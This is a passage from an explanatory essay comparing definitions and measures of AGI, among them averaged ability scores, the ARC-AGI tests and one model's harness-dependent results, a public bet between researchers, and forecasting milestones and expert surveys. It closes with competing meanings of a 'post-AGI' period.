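*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

*M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* falls towards 0. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates *M*ₚ for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

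| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published 57%. The 16% at *p* = 0 is also slightly misleading, because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. With an exact zero, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0%, but its coherence score would still be about 22%.

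The score depends much more on the range of *p*. If a system scores zero on one ability, every average with *p* at or below 0 is also zero, so half the range contributes nothing. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%. Fourati argues that the wider range is a reasonable compromise between ignoring weaknesses and letting them determine the whole score. But nothing about GPT-5 itself determines the choice, so both the 24% and 57% scores depend partly on how its abilities are averaged.

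Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the two tests differ in tasks and difficulty, so their percentages aren't on the same scale. A harder or easier puzzle test would have matched a different average.

Strict averages can jump when a system improves modestly in one area. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage instead of 0%. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 55%.

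The main disagreement is over whether strong abilities can make up for a missing one, and the answer surely varies by ability. A deaf mathematician might score close to zero for auditory processing, and a strict average would put their general intelligence near zero, which is absurd. But an employee who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle in almost any job. No single value of *p* gives the right result in both cases, so the full list of scores is more useful than either average.

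### Do human tests work on machines?

People who do well on one part of an intelligence test usually do fairly well on the others, which is partly why a short test can predict their performance on many tasks it doesn't include. Language models break this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for visual reasoning, a combination that would be very rare in a person. A good result on one human test is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a person's.

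Hendrycks and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, including research showing that many abilities of AI systems improve together as developers use more compute in pre-training. But this general tendency doesn't establish that a particular test predicts how well one model will do a particular job.

Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may lack "construct validity" for computers, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A history quiz tests the memory of a person without books, but an AI system with a search engine may pass it without remembering anything. Human tests can also underrate an AI system's ability. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points available for speed, on tasks that included reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer, and slow hardware or a slow connection could have caused some of those failures.

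Google DeepMind published its own list of ten cognitive abilities in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (including planning and resisting a wrong impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic faculties. The list leaves out speed because speed partly depends on hardware.

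An evaluator would give the AI system private tasks for every faculty, and give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An independent organisation would check the tasks and results. The evaluator would then calculate the share of people the system beats at each faculty.

This produces a profile of ten results with no overall score, so it avoids the averaging problem. A system that scores below the median of the human sample on any one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. Scoring above the median on all ten is a lower standard than it sounds, because the median adult can't program at all. A system could beat the median adult at programming and still be far worse than the median programmer, whom it would have to match to reach the Competent level of the earlier grid.

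The framework is mostly a plan. Its published profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) acknowledged in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that tests were most lacking for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

Burnell and colleagues also discuss whether to test a bare model or the complete product, with its tools, stored instructions and surrounding software. They choose the complete product because that is what people use and companies often don't disclose how its parts work. They concede that this is a bit like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. People's interpretations of Astra's best-known result depended on the same choice between testing the model and testing the product.

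### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg, who worked on both of the DeepMind frameworks, had earlier developed a measure with Marcus Hutter that doesn't mention people at all. In 2007 they turned their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a video game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates μ. The sum includes every environment a computer could generate.

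The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. A game whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while a game that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the 10-bit game adds 0.5/1,024 to its score. An agent gets a high score only by doing well in many environments, and it can't prepare for all of them individually.

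Nobody can calculate this score exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and even a single weight can be impossible to calculate, because a tester would have to find the shortest program for an environment by ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A tester can approximate the score by running an agent in a sample of short programs with a time limit, but the result depends on the sample, the limit and the programming language.

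The weights also make the score a poor test for AGI, because an environment as complicated as an office would get almost no weight compared with very simple games. The formula is best understood as a precise statement of the idea that intelligence is success across unfamiliar situations.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, also emphasizes unfamiliar situations, but people can run his tests in practice. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can often produce skill by supplying enough training examples. He instead judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

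The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private set. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This doesn't show that a typical person could solve every puzzle.

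ARC-AGI-3, the third test, uses simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people on 135 games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Counting actions matters because a system that tries thousands of random moves may finish without having learned much.

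AI systems scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The foundation cited its human data as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. A few months later, Astra scored 99.9%.

### Astra's two scores

The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that pass information between a model and a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

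| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write during the game. With the adapter, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older parts of a long session. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When effort was held constant, the adapter raised the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and by about 80 points at the low setting.

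The lower score measures how well Astra learns a game when its own notes are its only record of its earlier reasoning. All companies' models can use this harness, so it gives the fairer comparison between them. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to pass this way. The higher score measures Astra together with the memory management that OpenAI built for it. This is closer to the human test in one respect, since people could remember their reasoning from a minute earlier.

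The adapter supplies continuity but doesn't solve any games, and a weaker model gains much less from it, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes the foundation's estimate that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would score roughly 30% with a similar harness, up from its listed 7.8%. If the estimate is right, both the model and the harness made a large difference, and the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% overstates how much better Astra is than its predecessor.

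The foundation found that Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it needed about half as many. The baseline came only from players who finished the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful people. The foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans even after it could finish the games. It acknowledged that this was wrong and that Astra had passed human level on its measure.

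While playing the games, Astra made up a compact notation to record the positions of objects and the order in which to move them. In a separate experiment, the foundation let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so the foundation treats the results with code as the joint performance of the model and its software.

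### Why a perfect score is not proof

By the time the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that reaching the top of the scale would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and pressing the same button in the same situation always gives the same result. Real life often has none of these features. For example, two clients may respond differently to the same proposal from a manager.

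Passing the foundation's tests also doesn't prove a system is AGI because the tests leave other human skills unmeasured. The foundation designs them around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a system that fails badly lacks something people have. Such a failure counts strongly against AGI, but passing removes only that objection. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

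The foundation gave its warning in advance, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard after the fact. But the direction of its next test deserves scrutiny. The foundation is considering how to measure AI that improves itself and makes open-ended innovations, and most people can't improve an AI system or make a major innovation. Tests of those abilities may be very useful, but failing them would no longer show that a system lacks something ordinary people have.

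ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. The list doesn't specify the harness for each score, so the small differences mean little. Some other models remain far behind, and a high score on one test of general reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score on the next. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.81% on the third.

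### What the other definitions imply about Astra

Astra has no complete result under the other definitions. The Levels of AGI grid has no agreed benchmark, DeepMind has not published a profile of Astra, and the Legg-Hutter score cannot be computed. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Astra's adapter score doesn't justify giving it full marks for memory. The adapter preserved information during a game. Hendrycks and colleagues define memory storage as keeping what one has learned from recent experience, and their examples include remembering a conversation from the day before. Astra might do well on a test of that, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include one.

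Astra's results on work with ordinary software were less striking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional work, but reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer to complete practical tasks. Even if that was the best result at the time, it was far below the 99.9% on the games. An employer would still need someone to watch a system that fails a sizeable share of routine computer tasks.

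Astra also looked less like a breakthrough in a broader comparison. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scored Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index when the model came out, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A composite index can hide a large gain in one ability, just as an AGI score can hide a large gap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Astra was the first model to cross a threshold.

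### The ten-task bet

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if AI fell short, and Marcus would give $2,000 if it succeeded. Both accepted that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

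The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
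7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. A panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

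The pass mark is well above what a well-educated adult can do. By the bettors' count, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, experts could do two more, and the other four are at the limit of what the best humans can do. A system that does all six easier tasks still needs two of the hardest to pass. Participants in gleem's forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, observed that nobody uses these tasks to measure human intelligence. Passing would be good evidence of AGI, but failing could mean only that the system can't do things almost no human can, such as write a prize-winning screenplay.

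When Astra appeared, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That judgment already looked rather strict for the fourth task, because Astra had just learned a series of unfamiliar games and finished most levels in fewer moves than people did. However, those games are much simpler than most commercial video games, and the task requires success at almost any game.

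Later results in mathematics give more reason to doubt that assessment. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce, among other results, a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. That result is easily comparable in importance to a Nobel-winning discovery. But the ninth task also requires little or no human involvement, and VentureBeat reports that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

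The tenth task looks closer. Under a later clarification, a system would have to convert all 20 papers in a set from different areas of mathematics into checkable form, using only results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. Producing one new proof in checkable form does not pass that test. But the judges may count a task as feasible even if nobody has formally attempted it, and after the November proof it would be hard to argue that AI cannot convert ordinary published papers.

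## The milestones forecasters use, and how the choice moves the date

Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges before they bet, so someone can declare a winner. Most predictions about AGI have no agreed tasks or judges. If one person predicts AGI by 2030 and another by 2050, and neither specifies what would count, they can look at the same system in 2031 and both conclude that they were right. A forecast needs a milestone, meaning an event defined precisely enough that someone with no stake in the answer could tell whether it has happened.

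In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that forecasting websites have to replace "reaching AGI" with concrete criteria, which cover less than most people mean by AGI. Narrower targets are easier to reach, so forecasts on these websites probably give earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions.

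### The main milestones, from easier to harder

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from the public, has two well-known AGI questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. It requires a single system to pass a typed Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The same system must also answer common-sense language puzzles about as well as people do, beat roughly three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In October 2025 the question was still open, and forecasters estimated a date of August 2027.

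Barnett (2020) set a harder version, often called "strong AGI", in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to a suitable robot, average at least 90% on a large collection of subject exams with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. In October 2025, the estimated date was October 2033. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki copied the page for the still-open question, the estimate had moved to September 2032. Leading models already score around 90% on exams of this kind, so the date may depend mostly on the robotics.

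The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company could still employ hundreds of engineers at that point, because the milestone depends on which it would give up if it had to choose. No company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer the answer from indirect evidence.

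The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a milestone that covers far more jobs. A commercially available AI system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

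Top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best. A TED-AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and can adapt to new situations and learn new skills as they do. This is close to the Virtuoso or Superhuman level in Morris and colleagues' grid, depending on what "best" means. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

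High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the most common milestone in surveys of AI researchers, but its definition varies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) uses a very demanding one, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines *could* do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

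Other surveys define HLMI in ways that are easier to meet. A survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016 required machines to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limits HLMI to cognitive tasks, and the forecasters in its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030. A quoted date for HLMI is therefore unclear unless it comes with the definition used.

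The other milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues is full automation of labour, which is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The exception for jury members and the instruction to consider only feasibility apply here too.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it doesn't fit on this scale of difficulty. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often take this to mean that the economy grows ten times faster. If the world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, it would instead grow by 30% a year and double in under three years rather than about 23. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists a lower standard of 10% growth a year, which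 Microsoft's Satya Nadella has proposed for AGI itself. Statisticians could check either figure, but only after the growth had happened.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people have built it into widely used products and workflows. In the third, it measurably affects productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

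The stages can be far apart. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began to adopt it. AI may spread faster, since companies can deliver software over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But having many users doesn't mean the economy has reorganised around AI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

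| Milestone | Main requirement | Physical work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus weak AGI | Four tests that many people can pass | No | Capability, publicly announced |
| Automated Coder | AI worth more to the leading company than its human coders | No | Capability |
| Metaculus strong AGI | Harder tests, including robotics | One assembly task | Capability, publicly announced |
| The 2026 panel's AGI | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | No | Capability, on sale |
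| TED-AI | Matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Capability |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Not excluded | Capability |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Included | Capability |
| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not specified | Transformation |

The order of the rows is approximate. An AI could be an excellent coder before it can pass for a human over two hours of conversation, or the reverse. The milestone in the last row could come before some of those above it if AI that falls short of TED-AI spreads quickly enough to transform the economy.

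None of these milestones marks the second stage, when AGI is in ordinary use. The 2026 panel's milestone comes closest, but a product can be on sale for years before most firms use it. There are few forecasts of the second stage, so someone planning for it has to guess how long after the first stage it will come.

Sarma and colleagues sometimes blur their own distinction between feasibility and deployment. Their summary describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues explicitly told respondents to think about feasibility. The misreading is understandable, because "automation" sounds like something that has already happened, and some respondents may have made the same mistake.

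### A survey with two answers 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. This made people with strong views about AI risk less likely to dominate the sample.

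The organisers assigned questions at random, so 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. Half the respondents gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The rest estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%. For example, if three researchers give probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for 2040, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2040, although two of the three gave very different probabilities.

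| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation of labour, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Yet the researchers expected HLMI 69 years earlier. They were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap probably comes from the questions themselves rather than from a difference between the two groups.

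In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues wrongly attribute Müller and Bostrom's standard to the survey by Grace and colleagues. That standard requires machines to do most professions at least as well as a typical human, and Grace and colleagues never put it to their respondents. The error makes the gap look easier to explain than it is, because machines would naturally meet such a low standard long before they could do every job.

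### Why the two questions diverge

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other question might have allowed for wars or disasters that set AI back. In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee doubts that this explains the seven-decade gap, because most respondents would need to have read the wording very closely. Disruption would also have to be both likely and severe to delay the date that much.

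Another possibility is that respondents thought about physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", though one result counts against this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), groups their answers. The largest group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and then medical practitioners and managers. If physical work were the main reason for the late date, far more respondents would probably have named jobs like plumber and roofer.

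The examples that people saw first may have mattered more. The HLMI group had just considered 4 tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The other group had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and a job they chose themselves as especially hard to automate. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any task on the list. Someone who has just thought about surgery may well give a later date for "everything" than someone who has just thought about laundry.

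The former employee similarly guesses that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified. A manager's job includes deciding which problems deserve attention, and few people would call that a task. Researchers could test this with existing data by checking whether respondents who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

The way the survey asked for probabilities also changed the dates, even under the same definition. People asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put it 34 years away, while those asked when it would reach a given probability put it 17 years away. The group also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, three years longer than it expected AI to take to master *every* task. Few people answered both questions, so this doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves, but the averages fit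 together poorly. Both results are reasons to treat even the 2047 date as a rough average of unsettled opinions.

The 2116 date is even less reliable. Half the respondents gave no probability for any year after about 2073, so their contribution to the curve after that is extrapolated. The method also assumes that each milestone will happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe. The answer to this question has shifted by decades in both directions between surveys. The former employee reads 2116 as roughly "maybe never", which seems more sensible than treating it as a date.

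The 69-year gap is therefore only a rough measure of how much definitions matter, but it is strong evidence that the choice of question can move the result by decades. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgements involved in turning such answers into dates, and combining the two questions in its analysis gives 2073. But most people who cite the survey mention only the HLMI result, so their readers see the earlier date without learning that the same survey also produced a much later one.

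Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also give different forecasts depending on the definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which they gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 under one definition and 13% by 2070 under another.

### The June 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In June 2026, it published new AGI forecasts from a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the institute's definition. They then gave a date for this, assuming it happens.

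The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the overall probability of AGI at 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in about 2057. Medians from separate questions don't have to combine this neatly, but the overall 50% date is probably several years later than 2050.

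The panel's 2050 and the 2047 from Grace and colleagues also come from different people forecasting different milestones, so the similar dates don't show that experts have barely changed their minds since 2023. The panel's milestone is easier in that it leaves out physical work, accepts failure on up to a tenth of the relevant tasks in each occupation, and lets the AI cost five times as much as a person. It is harder in that the system must be on sale and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies.

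The institute's wording isn't consistent. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95% of lawyers, accountants and engineers, but not the best of them, could meet the definition in the main text and fail the one in the footnote.

A vote at least provides a way to resolve the question, but the forecasts then depend partly on how strictly experts expect the panel to apply the definition, and those who saw the arguments over Astra might reasonably expect a long dispute. An earlier question in the same project had a more serious problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 critique, objects that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would judge progress by 2030 to be "rapid" and then reported the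 average, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. If every panellist were certain that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", the average would be the same, even though nobody expected the panel as a whole to choose it. The AGI question avoids this by asking for the probability of a majority.

The same survey provides some evidence that AI could have a transformative impact before AGI arrives. Experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. By the calculation above, the median expert put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. A few very high answers can pull an average above the median, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. But at least some of these experts seem to expect enormous effects from systems that the panel wouldn't yet call AGI.

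### How much of the disagreement is about words

Some disputes between forecasters are only about vocabulary, such as the one between the computer scientist and the economist. Sarma and colleagues accept that definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement, but they find that a lot remains when definitions and information are the same. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

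That finding is RAND's judgement from a review of the literature, and RAND did not test it with an experiment. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. But other evidence is consistent with the finding. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the panel's first surveys, attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts on identically worded questions to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

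One of those questions asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are mathematical problems on a published list with an established prize, so there is little room to argue about what the milestone means. The experts still disagreed about what AI would be able to do, with a quarter giving a probability of 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

The 2026 survey included another precise milestone, an AI system succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. All three groups were given the same definition, and METR publishes the measurements, but their median forecasts still ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

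In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, given the same hypothetical test results. They still disagreed considerably about how to interpret those results. The sample was small, but the exercise comes closer than most to holding the evidence fixed.

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions of fact. The first is whether more compute and data, with modest improvements to current methods, will be enough for AGI. Under roughly the same definition of AGI, people who think so expect it between the late 2020s and early 2030s, while those who think deep learning needs to be replaced expect it in the 2050s or later. The second is how quickly firms and governments will adopt AI once it is capable enough, which mainly affects dates for transformative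 AI. The third is how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level at important tasks, which affects the interval between milestones such as Automated Coder and TED-AI.

A common definition would therefore remove some false disagreements and make the real ones easier to see, though new test results may not settle the real ones quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Forecasters this far apart can expect similar benchmark scores next year and still disagree about whether AGI will soon follow.

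## What a post-AGI period is and what it would require

Companies and economists increasingly write about a "post-AGI" period, but they disagree about when it would begin. It could begin when the first AGI system exists, when people use AGI widely, or when a shortage of human labour no longer limits economic output. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2030, most large firms rely on it by 2038, and human labour stops limiting output in 2055. "Post-AGI" could then describe 2031, when most jobs have changed little, or 2056, when the economy could keep growing without any workers.

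### Who uses which meaning

Google DeepMind's job listing *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* describes research on how AI could develop "in a post-AGI world" and what might speed up or stop that development. This research applies as soon as one AGI system exists, even if it never leaves the laboratory. Another Google DeepMind listing seeks someone to study AGI's political, economic, social and cultural effects, which depend mostly on how many people use it. An earlier advertisement combined the two subjects, covering the step from AGI to ASI along with law, education and machine consciousness, according to 404 Media's *google deepmind is hiring a post agi research scientist*. The article also repeated a common criticism that talk of AGI's enormous future effects helps AI companies market themselves and distracts from the harm their systems do now. That may be true of the job title, but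 the questions are worth studying either way.

Most forecasting milestones mark when a capable system exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages (capability, deployment and transformation), which come close to covering all three meanings of "post-AGI". The match isn't exact, because an economy can transform while it still depends on human labour, as happened in the industrial revolution.

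Economists tend to care less about the first system. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), which starts from the Marxist premise that profit comes from human labour, separates what AGI can technically replace from what firms actually use it for, and treats the speed of adoption as decisive. Other economists use the most demanding meaning. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes an "Age of AGI" with this production function:

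*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines, meaning AI compute and robots. The plus sign means that machines and people are interchangeable, so an economy short of people can build more machines. This requires robots that can do any physical job and AI that can do any mental one, which is far more than most definitions of AGI include.

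### How Google DeepMind defines AGI and ASI

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed account of how AI might develop after the first AGI system. Their co-authors include Legg, who proposed the term AGI, and Hutter. The paper uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one person or, more concretely, one that matches median human performance on most mental tasks. It equates this with the "Competent" level in Morris and colleagues' grid, but the match is loose because that level refers to the median *skilled* adult. Genewein and colleagues aren't much concerned by such gaps, because they think of intelligence as a continuum, like the Legg-Hutter score, and only need AGI and ASI to be far apart.

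By their standard, an ASI would have to outperform, on virtually any problem, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on it for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It would also have to be perhaps ten times faster. If the group had 20,000 members, the ASI would need to do better in one year than the experts could with 200,000 person-years of work. The experts are limited to 2010 technology and knowledge because they could otherwise, in principle, build an ASI themselves and have it solve the problem.

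Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder still to meet, since people working with AI may remain useful for a long time.

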